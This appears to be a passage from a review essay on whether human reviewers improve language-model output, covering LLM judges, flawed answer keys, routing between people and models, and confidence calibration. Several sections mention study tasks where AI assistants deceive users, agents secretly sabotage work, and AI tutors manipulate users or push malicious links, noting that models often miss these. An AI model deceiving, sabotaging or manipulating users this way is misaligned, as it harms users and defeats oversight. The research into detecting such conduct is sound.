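In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models beat human experts on a virology test, averaging 0.277 against the experts' 0.222. But on most of the tests, the best model alone scored higher than the novices using models. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, models alone scored 0.605 and the assisted novices scored 0.422.

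Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, was an exception. The assisted novices averaged 0.278 on it, while the best model alone scored 0.211. The paper suggests that going back and forth with a model helps most on open-ended problems. So people without expertise can sometimes add something, though asking a model several questions is different from correcting a single draft.

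Less knowledgeable people don't always gain more from using a model. *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (2025) asked people to reframe a design problem. Among those who used a model, participants who had done well on a knowledge quiz produced framings that were 12.5% more novel than the other participants' framings. The paper concludes that the model widened the gap between experts and novices.

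### Why help is hardest to check where it is most welcome

People's sense of how useful a model is can mislead them in the same way. *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (Hayati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 researchers for one to two weeks as they used ChatGPT and its Deep Research mode, which searches for sources and writes a report with citations. Each researcher's project drew on their main field and a second field. Twelve were highly confident in their main field, but only four were highly confident in the second.

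Participants in a study by Hayati and colleagues found AI most helpful in the field they knew less well. A specialist in operations management learned little about that subject from it but much more about labour economics. The researchers call this an "expertise paradox", because people most needed help where they were least able to check it. One participant, who works on machine learning and was new to virology, admitted being "not a good verifier of the area".

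The researchers rated how helpful the AI had been, but nobody checked whether its answers were correct. High ratings in the second field could therefore mean that the answers were good or that nobody noticed the errors. The researchers may have been less impressed in their main fields because they already knew the material or because they could see the mistakes.

These were also experienced researchers moving into a nearby subject, so they were more like IG's marketing specialists than its software developers. Some of their skills carried over. One caught a summary that credited a real paper with a finding it did not contain, an error anyone can find by opening the paper.

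### When trained reviewers did worse than untrained ones

The strongest evidence against relying on expertise comes from tutoring. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 professionally trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether messages to students were effective praise, which should credit a student's effort, not their ability. Everyone first completed a short training module. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had decided the right answers. Participants saw GPT-4's verdict on each message, sometimes with an explanation or highlighting. The researchers arranged for 80% of these verdicts to be right.

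| Result, averaged over the versions with AI | Tutors | People recruited online |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts corrected (*c*) | 30% | 20% |
| Right verdicts kept (*p*) | 82% | 89% |
| Final accuracy | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| Break-even accuracy | 63% | 65% |

Both groups lowered accuracy below GPT-4's 80%, and the tutors lowered it more. The tutors caught more of GPT-4's errors, but they also overruled more of its correct verdicts, which were four times as common as its errors.

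This may not contradict the idea that knowledge makes a better reviewer, because the tutors don't seem to have known more about this task. Without AI, they were right 69.6% of the time and the others 71.4%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The tutors were 22 years old on average, and the training module may have taught the others whatever the tutors already knew. So the gap between reviewer and reference expert was about the same for both groups, but the groups differed in how willing they were to overrule the AI.

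Chen and colleagues suggest that the tutors were sceptical of the AI or confident in their own expertise. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment with 249 people on logic questions, found that participants who overestimated their own competence relied less on the AI's advice, which fits the second explanation. A professional title can also make reviewers rely less on the AI if it brings more confidence than knowledge. Organisations choosing reviewers for a model's drafts would learn more from testing candidates on a sample of the work than from their job titles.

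### How few studies measure the gap directly

A direct test would have people with different levels of knowledge review the same drafts, and would measure how far each draft was from a reference expert's answer before and after review. Almost no published research does this. The tutoring experiment comes closest, since it has a known draft accuracy, two groups of reviewers and a panel of experts. However, it concerns yes-or-no judgements, and the two groups turned out to know about the same amount.

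Two studies measure how close a text is to a clinician's version, but neither uses real reviewers. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) compares model-written replies to patients with clinicians' own replies, scoring how much of the clinician's reply is in the draft and how much of the draft a clinician could keep. Researchers could apply the same score after a nurse or a general practitioner had edited the draft, but the paper scores only unedited drafts. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) includes edits to summaries of hospital stays and uses clinician-written summaries as the reference. But the edits are simulated, and the paper does not claim that they exactly reproduce what busy clinicians would do.

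Other studies used real editors but didn't judge the results against an expert standard. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, editing brought model drafts measurably closer to the editor's own writing style. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) reports that climate scientists kept most of the sentences in a model's draft, at least in some form, and added so much that most of the longer final text was new. The scientists seem to have kept good work and filled in what was missing, but the draft may instead have anchored them, since comparing the sentences doesn't show whether the ones they kept were good.

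*Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* bears more directly on the reviewer's knowledge. Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) analysed 869 keystroke logs from the abstract-editing experiment in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* and scored the text on qualities such as coherence and how clearly it shows who is doing what. Editing didn't improve the abstracts overall on these measures. The weakest passages got better and the strongest got worse, though almost any rewriting would tend to move extreme passages towards the average.

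Editors' education affected how they worked. When editors with at least a master's degree knew that a model had written the abstract, the share of their edits that involved restructuring fell by 16 percentage points, and the share that replaced words and phrases rose by 19. Less educated editors treated AI-written and human-written abstracts in much the same way. In the original experiment, participants with a PhD had also edited AI-written abstracts more heavily than others when nobody told them the source. But neither paper shows whether the better-educated editors got closer to what a leading expert would have written. The data could help answer that, because every AI-written abstract has a published counterpart by the researchers who did the work and know it best. As a group, the edited AI abstracts remained as different from human-written ones as before.

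In one study of heart disease, the reviewers knew less about the subject than the specialists who judged the results, and those specialists were a good standard. For *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise* (2024), general cardiologists assessed test results from 204 patients, some of whom might have had an inherited heart condition. Two months later they saw their assessments next to those of AMIE, a Google system, and could revise their own. Specialists in inherited heart disease then compared AMIE's assessments with the cardiologists' original ones, and the original ones with the revised ones. These comparisons can show whether AMIE helps a general cardiologist, but not whether a general cardiologist improves on AMIE. That would also require comparing the revised assessments with AMIE's. And since all the reviewers were general cardiologists, the study can't show how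 the result would change if the reviewers knew more or less about the subject.

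## What follows when the reference standard or the judge is at fault

Comparing a draft with a reference expert's answer before and after review shows whether the draft improved, but only if the expert's answer is right. Reference experts make mistakes and disagree with one another. Researchers who replace them with a language model to save money get a judge with faults of its own.

### Distance to the reference

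Let *d*(*x*, *r*) be the distance between a piece of work *x* and the reference *r*, on any scale where 0 means a perfect match. The change in distance from review is

*d*(draft, *r*) − *d*(final output, *r*).

A positive result means that the reviewer brought the work closer to the reference.

Suppose the right dose of a drug for a certain child is 120 mg, but the reference expert made an arithmetic error and wrote 100 mg. The model's draft gives the correct dose, and a reviewer who makes the same error changes it to 100 mg. The study records an improvement of 20 mg because the answer now matches the reference, although the review made a correct dose wrong.

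The same thing can happen across a whole study. If a model gets 90 of 100 questions right but the reference expert is wrong on 6 of those 90, the model's measured accuracy will be only 84%. If the reviewer shares the expert's six mistaken beliefs and changes those drafts, measured accuracy rises from 84% to 90% while real accuracy falls from 90% to 84%. The reviewer appears to have corrected 6 of the model's 16 errors, but all six changes replaced right answers with wrong ones.

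Faults in the reference matter more as models improve. If the expert gets 6 of 100 questions wrong and the model gets 50 right, about 3 of the model's 53 apparent errors are really the expert's. If the model gets 98 right, about 6 of its 8 apparent errors are the expert's.

### Physicists who had the wrong answers

*TheoPhysEval* (Raju, 2026) tests AI agents on 50 research problems in theoretical physics. Physicists had solved the problems but never published the solutions, so the models could not have memorised them. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day, while experts in adjacent specialties would need much longer.

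The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, at first seemed to have solved nearly 90% of the problems. According to Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, the researchers gave it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. On several problems, Astra replied that the human solution was wrong. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes Raju as saying that the researchers then went back to the experts, who found subtle errors deep in their own calculations. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50, and the problem it missed was something of a trick question.

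Astra's first score of nearly 90% was probably 44 out of 50. If so, five of its six apparent errors were mistakes in the experts' answer key, and the experts were right on about 45 of their own problems. If they had reviewed Astra's work and replaced every answer that differed from theirs, they would have lowered its accuracy from 98% to 90%. Scored against their original answer key, its accuracy would have appeared to rise from 88% to 100%.

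A lack of specialist knowledge cannot explain these errors, because the people who made them had set the problems. One of them was Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who now has Astra check one of his old papers a day. He told Kagan-Kans that it produces comments on almost every one.

Published tests have the same problem on a larger scale. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists checked problems from their own subfields in six physics benchmarks. On four of the benchmarks, they examined 250 questions on which every answer by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. They attributed only 12 of these failures to the model. On another 95 questions, the grader had rejected a right answer. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the key had √6*P*/18, which is equal to it. The remaining 143 questions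 had a wrong reference answer, or were ambiguous or incomplete. The model was not necessarily right on those, since an incomplete question may have no single right answer.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47% to 79% after the faulty questions were removed and the answers regraded. The two scores cover different sets of questions, but a gap that large could reverse a decision about whether to use review. A reviewer with a break-even accuracy of 75% would seem sure to help a model that scores 47% but would probably harm one that scores 79%.

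The corrected scores may be slightly too high. On those four benchmarks, the physicists looked only at questions the model had apparently failed, so they would have missed any wrong answer that matched a wrong key. Raju's team also went back to the experts because of the apparent mistakes. A fairer check would also include some questions where the model and the key agree.

### When reference experts disagree

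A physicist can find an error by redoing the calculation, but experts who grade an essay or a treatment plan may disagree without any of them having made a mistake.

Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three trained examiners mark the same 15 answers to a mock Thai bar exam, using the official marking rules and the same model answers. The study measured the examiners' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.75 on two of the three questions and −0.34, worse than chance, on the third.

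The third question was about company directors. Some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the code that decides the matter, and the marking rules do not cover that omission. One examiner gave such answers 1 or 2 out of 10, and the other two gave them between 6 and 8.

A reviewer who belongs to the reference expert's school can therefore seem more skilled than one who doesn't. Adding the missing citation to a draft might raise the strict examiner's mark from 1 to 8, but the other two examiners' marks only from 7 to 8. A reviewer trained by the strict examiner would make that edit every time. An equally able reviewer from the other school might leave the citation out and spend the time on the argument, and the strict examiner would think the review had achieved little. House style has the same effect when a firm's own partners grade its reviewers.

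Having the same expert mark both the draft and the final output solves part of the problem. If the expert marks everything two points too low, the difference between the two marks is unaffected. But the expert's school of thought still affects the difference, because it determines how much the expert values each edit.

Averaging the marks of four experts halves the typical random error if their errors are independent, but it doesn't reduce a bias they all share. Four examiners from one school are therefore little better than one at avoiding that school's biases. Averaging can also hide disagreement: marks of 1, 7 and 7 average 5, a mark that none of the examiners gave. The main advantage of a panel may be that it shows which items have no agreed standard, which a single expert's marks can't show.

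In medicine, consistent differences between experts seem to matter less. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 186 physicians' verdicts on whether chatbot answers met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases, but which physician was judging explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Few were strict or lenient overall. There could still be different schools of thought, because a physician might be strict about emergency referrals and relaxed about tone.

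The odds that physicians disagreed more than doubled when a case lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Giving reference experts more complete information should reduce disagreement, though probably not by much, since these features explained only about 3% of it.

Discussion can also help. In the test of AI safety proposals by Baig and colleagues, agreement between researchers rose from 53% to 68% after they talked in pairs and the analysis kept only the preferences they felt strongly confident about. Agreement was measured between researchers from different pairs, so partners persuading each other cannot explain the rise. Some of the original disagreements had simple causes, such as one person misreading the proposal. It is unclear how much of the gain came from discussion rather than from dropping the less confident preferences.

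### A judge that overlooks the correction

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so many researchers have a language model grade the work. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested whether such a judge detects when a person's comment has improved an answer. Earlier research had found that revisions based on users' comments scored worse than revisions made without them.

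The researchers started with good answers to 500 difficult questions, mainly about programming, mathematics and logic. A model then planted errors of four kinds: it reversed cause and effect, left out a crucial detail, swapped one name for another, or inverted a logical condition. In one example, it removed the word that limited a delete command to inactive user accounts, so the command deleted every account. The model also wrote the comment that a user might make to explain the fix.

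Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised each of the 2,000 faulty answers, once with the comment and once without. Gemini 3 Flash had also planted the errors. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had dealt with the fault. In a separate comparison, it was given the question and both revisions, but not the comment, and chose the better revision or declared a tie.

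Don-Yehiya's team repeated the procedure with 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. They first used a model to filter out comments that reflected one user's preferences, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan. The last column of the table covers only the cases where the revision with feedback fixed the fault and the other revision did not.

| Errors and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed version |
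|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, large model | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted, small model | 49% | 81% | 81% |
| Real conversations, large model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real conversations, small model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback helped both models, and it did not have to be detailed. In a smaller test with planted errors, just telling the small model that its answer was wrong raised its success rate from 49% to about 60%.

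The judge often failed to favour the better revision. On planted errors, it preferred the large model's revisions made without feedback in 38% of cases and those made with feedback in 27%, with ties in the rest, even though more of the revisions made without feedback still contained the fault. In real conversations where only one revision had fixed the problem, the judge chose that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. The remaining cases include ties as well as choices of the worse revision.

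The judge could detect the planted errors. It chose the original answer over a faulty but otherwise almost identical copy at least 96% of the time. It seems to have missed the errors when the two revisions also differed in other ways. Feedback led to more substantive changes, while revisions made without it contained more stylistic changes, which the judge tended to favor.

Models were also worse at judging corrections they could not have made themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it chose the right one 88% of the time for errors it had fixed unaided, and 72% for errors it had fixed only with feedback. A reviewer is most useful for errors that the model cannot find alone, but a similar model is least reliable at judging corrections to those errors.

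The results from real conversations are much less certain than those from planted errors. People checked a sample of the verdicts on whether a fault was fixed, and agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real conversations. Some of the real "fixes" that the judge passed over may not have been fixes. Those verdicts also depended on whether the revision did what the user had asked, and the user may have been wrong. The 55% from planted errors is better evidence of a blind spot than the 34% from real conversations, because the researchers knew what the planted faults were.

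Nobody tested whether people would have chosen better. The researchers tried having people compare the revisions side by side and found it too difficult, because the answers were long and covered many subjects. Experts who grade long texts may well overlook the same corrections.

### How closely model judges match experts

In an early study, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compare pairs of answers to 25 questions in their own field. A model judge agreed with the dietitians' overall preference 68% of the time and with the psychologists' 64% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%.

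Newer judges do better, but their agreement with physicians varies by task and by model. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compares eight models with physicians on five sets of clinical cases. On emergency department cases, the best judge agreed with physicians 91% of the time, while physicians agreed with one another 88% of the time. On decisions about managing patients, the best judge agreed with physicians 84% of the time, compared with 95% among physicians. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with physicians 68% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 did so about 30% of the time.

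Agreement figures also depend on how researchers define the expert view. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports a median agreement of 0.83 across 13 studies. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

Model judges can also agree with most examiners while missing a standard that another applies. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 26 models mark the Thai bar exam answers. Of these, 22 marked roughly like the two lenient examiners, and none consistently marked like the strict one. A researcher who used these models to measure review would get steady results that left out one qualified examiner's standard, so a reviewer who added the missing citations would get little credit.

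Two other findings affect comparisons of edited and unedited drafts. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found that model judges relied more than experts did on overlap in wording between an answer and the reference, and often missed errors of context. An edit that borrows the reference's phrases could therefore score well without improving the content. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, a model judge passed a statistical test for replacing a human marker on solutions written by people, but failed it on solutions written by models. If that pattern holds generally, model judges will be least reliable on the unedited draft, which is the baseline for measuring what the reviewer added.

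### Which findings depend on the judge

In the experiment with Boston Consulting Group's consultants, GPT-4 made answers to the brand case less accurate but more coherent, so a study that measured only coherence would have reported that GPT-4 helped.

In finance and fiction, where the graders shared the reviewers' standards, a model judge might have measured different gains from expert review. It might have given less credit for changes in substance and more for changes in style, so the effect on total scores is hard to predict.

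Errors by judges may also have affected the evidence against review. Merali found that people make the output of the strongest models worse, but the expert graders may have favoured the models' polished prose. In the g-AMIE trial, a different panel might have approved some of the physicians' edits that the raters thought harmful, though it would have had to disagree with the raters quite often to reverse the result.

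Results are most reliable when the right answer does not depend on opinion. Researchers know which hotel reviews are fake, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. People judging the hotel reviews lowered the accuracy of an AI that was better at the task than they were, while students' comments in the programming experiment led to corrections in many faulty programs. Both effects are therefore real and not just a result of who did the grading.

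## Whether reviewers catch the model's errors, and whether those cases can be found in advance

When researchers know the right answers, they can count how often a person is right where the model is wrong. They can also test whether those cases can be predicted, for example from the model's own confidence. If so, experts could review only the drafts they would improve.

Two studies from 2026 found many cases where people could have corrected a model, but almost no way to find those cases in advance. Both recruited raters online who were not experts in the subjects, so the results are only a rough guide to what a doctor or lawyer would catch.

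### How often people are right where a model is wrong

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 1,886 questions. (This is a different Xu from the one who led the dermatology experiment.) The questions covered reading comprehension, logic puzzles, graduate-level science, fact-finding, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. Just over 420 people took part. Three to five of them answered each question, and the majority answer counted.

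The AI safety study by Shi and colleagues was larger, with 3,957 questions and 416 raters. Its questions included whether a household robot should refuse a task and whether an AI's message was deceptive. The table's figures for this study are for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its accuracy figures for the study by Xu's team come from a held-out set of 952 questions.

| Share of all questions | GPT-5-mini study | Sonnet 4.6 study |
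|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| Model right | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| People right, model wrong | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| At least one of them right | about 78% | 78.0% |

The third row is a share of all questions. On the questions that GPT-5-mini got wrong, people answered correctly about 29% of the time. They had not seen the model's answers, so they might correct its errors at a different rate as reviewers.

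The raters were more useful for correcting Sonnet's errors than a second model would have been. Choosing the correct answer whenever either Sonnet or the raters gave it would have produced 79.1% accuracy on held-out questions, compared with 74.9% for choosing the same way between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The two models tended to make the same mistakes, and Shi and colleagues found that the raters corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight question sets, although the raters were less accurate than Gemini overall.

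Some disagreements between people and models came from differences in caution rather than knowledge. On one group of robot tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only 2 that people accepted. But Sonnet correctly accepted 15 safe tasks that people refused, and people correctly accepted only 1 that Sonnet refused. Prompting Sonnet to be more cautious might have fixed some of its errors without a reviewer.

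Experts would probably correct more errors than these raters did, especially on the science questions. But models stronger than the three in these studies are now available, and they would leave fewer errors to correct.

### What routing gained

Both teams tried to capture these corrections by routing each question to either the model or people. The simplest rule that Xu and colleagues tested used the model's answer unless the model's confidence fell below a threshold. Other rules also used the person's confidence. The researchers set the thresholds on 40% of the questions and tested the rules on the rest.

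The best rules were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. That is a gain of four questions out of 952, three about facts that people could look up and one about science. Perfect routing would have gained about 85. Chance could easily explain a gain of four, and the study was far too small to detect an effect of that size reliably.

Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure, method of adjusting confidence scores, and pairing of people with a model. For each combination, they counted only the routing rule that scored best on the test questions. This favours routing, since some rules will do well by luck. Even so, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the person or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

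Some combinations did better. Choosing between Sonnet and unassisted raters according to whose answers were more consistent raised accuracy across all the test questions from 67.0% to 67.9%, a statistically significant gain. Other routers almost always made the same choice. One trained for Gemini chose the model every time and so missed all 418 questions that only people had answered correctly.

Routing questions by type seemed more promising. Xu's team had noticed that people and GPT-5-mini were good at different things. In one set of factual questions, the 12 that people got right and the model got wrong each needed only one search. People also noticed when an AI tutor was manipulating someone into revealing an email address, while the model was better at spotting suspicious links.

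Shi's team put patterns like these into a prompt for another model, GPT-5.4-mini, which routed each question to a person or the AI. On average, accuracy was about a point lower than the AI's alone, a difference that chance could explain, and 15 points lower than with perfect routing. The method gained about 5 points on detecting deceptive messages but lost 7 on cultural knowledge. The patterns from the earlier study did not carry over to new tasks, so an organisation would probably need to learn its reviewers' strengths from its own cases.

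### Why calibrated confidence can fail to find errors

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, a calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. Routing instead requires discrimination, which means that scores are higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

A model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated without discriminating at all between right and wrong answers. If a model is right on 70 of 100 questions and reports 70% confidence on every one, its confidence matches its overall accuracy but doesn't help identify the 30 wrong answers.

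The AUROC, a common measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the AUROC was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's, and 0.64 for agreement within the human committees.

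Researchers can correct poor calibration by rescaling the model's confidence scores. For example, if the model is right only 75% of the time when it reports 90%, they can change every 90% to 75%. But the usual methods keep the scores in the same order, so an answer wrongly ranked above another will not drop below it.

The worst results came from the deception transcripts. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of measuring or rescaling GPT-5-mini's confidence on 306 of them, and each had an AUROC of about 0.5. In one set, where AI agents might be secretly sabotaging their tasks, the model was wrong about 40% of the time but remained highly confident. A workflow that sent only low-confidence answers to a reviewer would have let most of these errors through.

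Good discrimination would still not be enough, because routing a question to a person helps only if the person would do better than the model. On the 122 test questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, it was right 38% of the time, so its low confidence did identify hard questions. But people's majority answer to those questions was right only 35% of the time.

To find better signals, Shi's team also trained several detectors on the internal activity of Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, to predict when its answers were wrong or when a person would do better. None consistently did better across the question sets than the person or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

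### The "no free lunch" theorem

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no general rule for combining a person's and a model's confidence scores is reliable, even if both are perfectly calibrated. They call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the less accurate party, whatever the situation. The proof covers yes-or-no questions and every fixed rule that combines the two probabilities into an answer, such as averaging them or following whoever is more confident.

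Never doing worse than both the model and the person is a low bar, but a rule for choosing between their judgments can meet it only by effectively always following the same one. The rule may switch only when the other is completely certain, with a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

In this invented example, a doctor and a model each estimate the probability that a patient is ill.

| Patients | Truth | Model's estimate | Doctor's estimate | Answer of the more confident |
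|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | healthy | 80% | 40% | ill (wrong) |
| 12 | ill | 80% | 100% | ill |
| 2 | ill | 100% | 40% | ill |
| 3 | healthy | 40% | 80% | ill (wrong) |
| 12 | ill | 100% | 80% | ill |
| 2 | ill | 40% | 100% | ill |

The doctor and the model are both calibrated. For example, the model gives 15 patients an 80% chance of being ill, and 12 of them are. If each answers "ill" whenever their estimate is above 50%, the doctor and the model each correctly classify 29 of the 34 patients. Following the more confident estimate for each patient gives the right answer for only 28.

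The rule fails because the model's 80% estimate is calibrated on average, but not when the doctor's opinion is taken into account. When the model's estimate is 80% and the doctor's is 40%, the patient is always healthy.

Peng and colleagues construct a similar counterexample for any rule that sometimes overrules the doctor and sometimes overrules the model. They take a pair of estimates for which the rule overrules the doctor, and build a set of patients in which the rule is wrong whenever that pair occurs. They add other patients to keep both the doctor and the model calibrated. In this set, which corresponds to the top three rows of the table, the rule does worse than the doctor and no better than the model. They build a second set, like the bottom three rows, from a pair for which the rule overrules the model. Across the two sets combined, the rule does worse than both the doctor and the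 model.

The theorem is about what a rule can guarantee, so a rule that fails in a contrived case could still work well in a hospital. It also assumes that only the number of right answers matters and that the rule has no information beyond the probabilities. It does not cover numerical estimates scored by squared error, where averaging two estimates always does at least as well as using the less accurate one.

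Records of past cases can overcome the limit set by the theorem. Someone who had seen enough patients like those in the table would learn to answer "healthy" whenever one estimate is 80% and the other 40%, and would be right about all 34. The routers in the two large studies learned from past answers, so the theorem does not explain why they gained so little. Their signals were probably too weak.

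The exception for certainty suggests a cautious policy in which reviewers change the draft only when they find an obvious error. This is guaranteed to work only if reviewers are always right when they feel certain, and real people are not. But it should prevent many of the harmful changes reviewers make when they overrule a strong model on a hunch.

### Models that make different mistakes from people

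People often have to use a model without knowing how good it is at the task. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) asked when they can be sure that using the model's estimate will not make their own worse. Byun and Wilder compare the result with the person working alone, so they are studying augmentation rather than the complementarity named in the title.

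If the person knew exactly how the model's estimates relate to the truth, any new information in them would help. Without that knowledge, whether the estimates help depends on whether the person and the model make the same errors. If the model's estimates tend to be too high when the person's are too low, the person can safely move a little towards the model's estimate. If their errors tend to go in the same direction, agreement between them may only reflect a shared mistake.

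For normally distributed errors and squared-error scoring, Byun and Wilder give an exact condition. Let δ be the smallest covariance that the person is sure exists between the model's estimates and the truth, and γ the largest possible covariance between the two parties' errors. Let *n* be the share of the variation in the person's own estimates that is noise. A guaranteed improvement is possible only if

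γ < δ*n*.

Suppose δ is 0.5. If 60% of the variation in a novice's estimates is noise, the novice can safely use the model as long as γ is below 0.3. For an expert, if only 20% of the variation is noise, γ must be below 0.1. Experts therefore need a model whose errors overlap much less with their own.

In tests of forecasts by GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.96 on a set of questions about future events. Some of that overlap is unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone counts as an error for both. The correlation was only 0.22 on 43 social science experiments, where the task was to predict the size of an effect.

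Byun and Wilder tried several prompts meant to make the model's errors different from people's. Only the prompt to reason as a contrarian produced a negative correlation between their errors, and only on the social science experiments. The model's own forecasts became less accurate, but combining them with people's forecasts reduced squared error by about 6%, compared with 3% for the ordinary prompt. Like Shi's finding about Gemini and the raters, this suggests that the most accurate adviser is not always the most useful.

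People may stop listening to an AI that is trained to be strong where they are weak. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, assume that people ignore an AI's advice when they feel confident, but still judge the AI by how often it agrees with them in those cases. In their model of behaviour, someone who sees the AI disagree on 40% of the questions they feel sure about will follow its advice on only 60% of the questions they feel unsure about.

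Suppose a person would be right on half of the questions they feel unsure about, and the AI on 90%. If the person follows the AI 60% of the time, they will be right on 74% of these questions, compared with 90% if they always followed it. Always agreeing with the person when they feel confident could lead them to trust the AI that much, but training a model to agree with people usually makes it worse at correcting them. Amin's team prove that, under their assumptions, one model generally cannot be best at both agreeing and correcting.

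One proposed solution is to train one model to agree with people and another to complement them, and to show advice from whichever suits the case. In tests on image classification, this raised accuracy by up to 9% over an ordinary model, and by 6% over a single model trained to improve the joint result. But the tests simulated people's responses to advice, using real data on their accuracy and confidence.

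In expert review, the method could reinforce a reviewer's worst mistakes, because a model trained to agree will endorse the error of an expert who is confident but wrong. This doesn't worsen the results in Amin and colleagues' simulation, since they assume that a confident person would have ignored a correction anyway, but a real expert might have reconsidered.

### How showing the model's answers affects corrections

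A workflow can show people the model's suggestions and let them decide, instead of choosing between separate answers. Xu's team showed 46 raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with brief explanations, on questions where the model's confidence was low. The raters' individual accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3% with it, just above the model's 37.7%.

| | Without help | With the two likeliest answers |
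|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer right | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Model's own answer wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% |

Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. The smaller gain on questions the model got wrong could be due to chance. Raters adopted one of the model's suggestions 77% of the time when its own answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. If these raters count as reviewers, their break-even point was a model accuracy of about 39%, and they improved on the model only because its accuracy on these difficult questions was slightly lower.

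Shi and colleagues tried to reduce this overreliance by showing raters three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order and hiding the model's confidence in each. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, the committees' accuracy still fell, from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it. On those it got right, accuracy rose by 7 points. Overall accuracy barely changed, falling from 62.5% to 61.7%, so the total alone would not have shown that the committees lost nearly half their correct answers on the questions Sonnet got wrong.

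Raters often did not choose a correct answer that was on the screen. In one case, an AI assistant had told a user that people in the user's demographic were less likely to have eating disorders, which assumed the user was male. It then claimed to have no information about the user's gender. All three unassisted raters recognised this as deceptive. Sonnet favoured "not deceptive" but also offered "deceptive" as an answer, with a reason, and two of the three assisted raters chose "not deceptive".

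These comparisons are observational. Shi's team collected the assisted and unassisted answers in separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned raters at random, so some of the difference could come from differences between the raters. The assistance was also weaker than it could have been on factual questions, because the version of Sonnet that made the suggestions could not search the web, unlike the version it was compared with.

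Even so, this kind of assistance works poorly with routing. A router already uses the model's answer on most questions the model gets right, so little is gained when assistance leads people to agree with those answers. But the corrections that people no longer make are lost. After routing, answers to the questions Sonnet got wrong were still 7 points less accurate with assisted raters than with unassisted ones.

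### Dividing a question into parts

Both teams also tried subtask delegation, in which people help only with the parts of a question that are difficult for the model. In the version by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini divided each question into an average of about nine smaller ones and answered them all. People helped with the answers in which its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of them, and the model then combined all the answers into a final one.

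Delegation worked best on factual questions that required several searches. On 20 of these, delegation produced the right answer 55% of the time, compared with 45% for people alone and 30% for the model alone. Each part of a question was a separate fact that someone could look up.

Delegation got all 17 test questions on deception wrong, although the model alone had got most of them right. In one transcript, an AI gardening tutor tried to make the user click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten questions about gardening, including weeds and keeping cats away, with none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. People could not correct that mistake by answering the gardening questions well.

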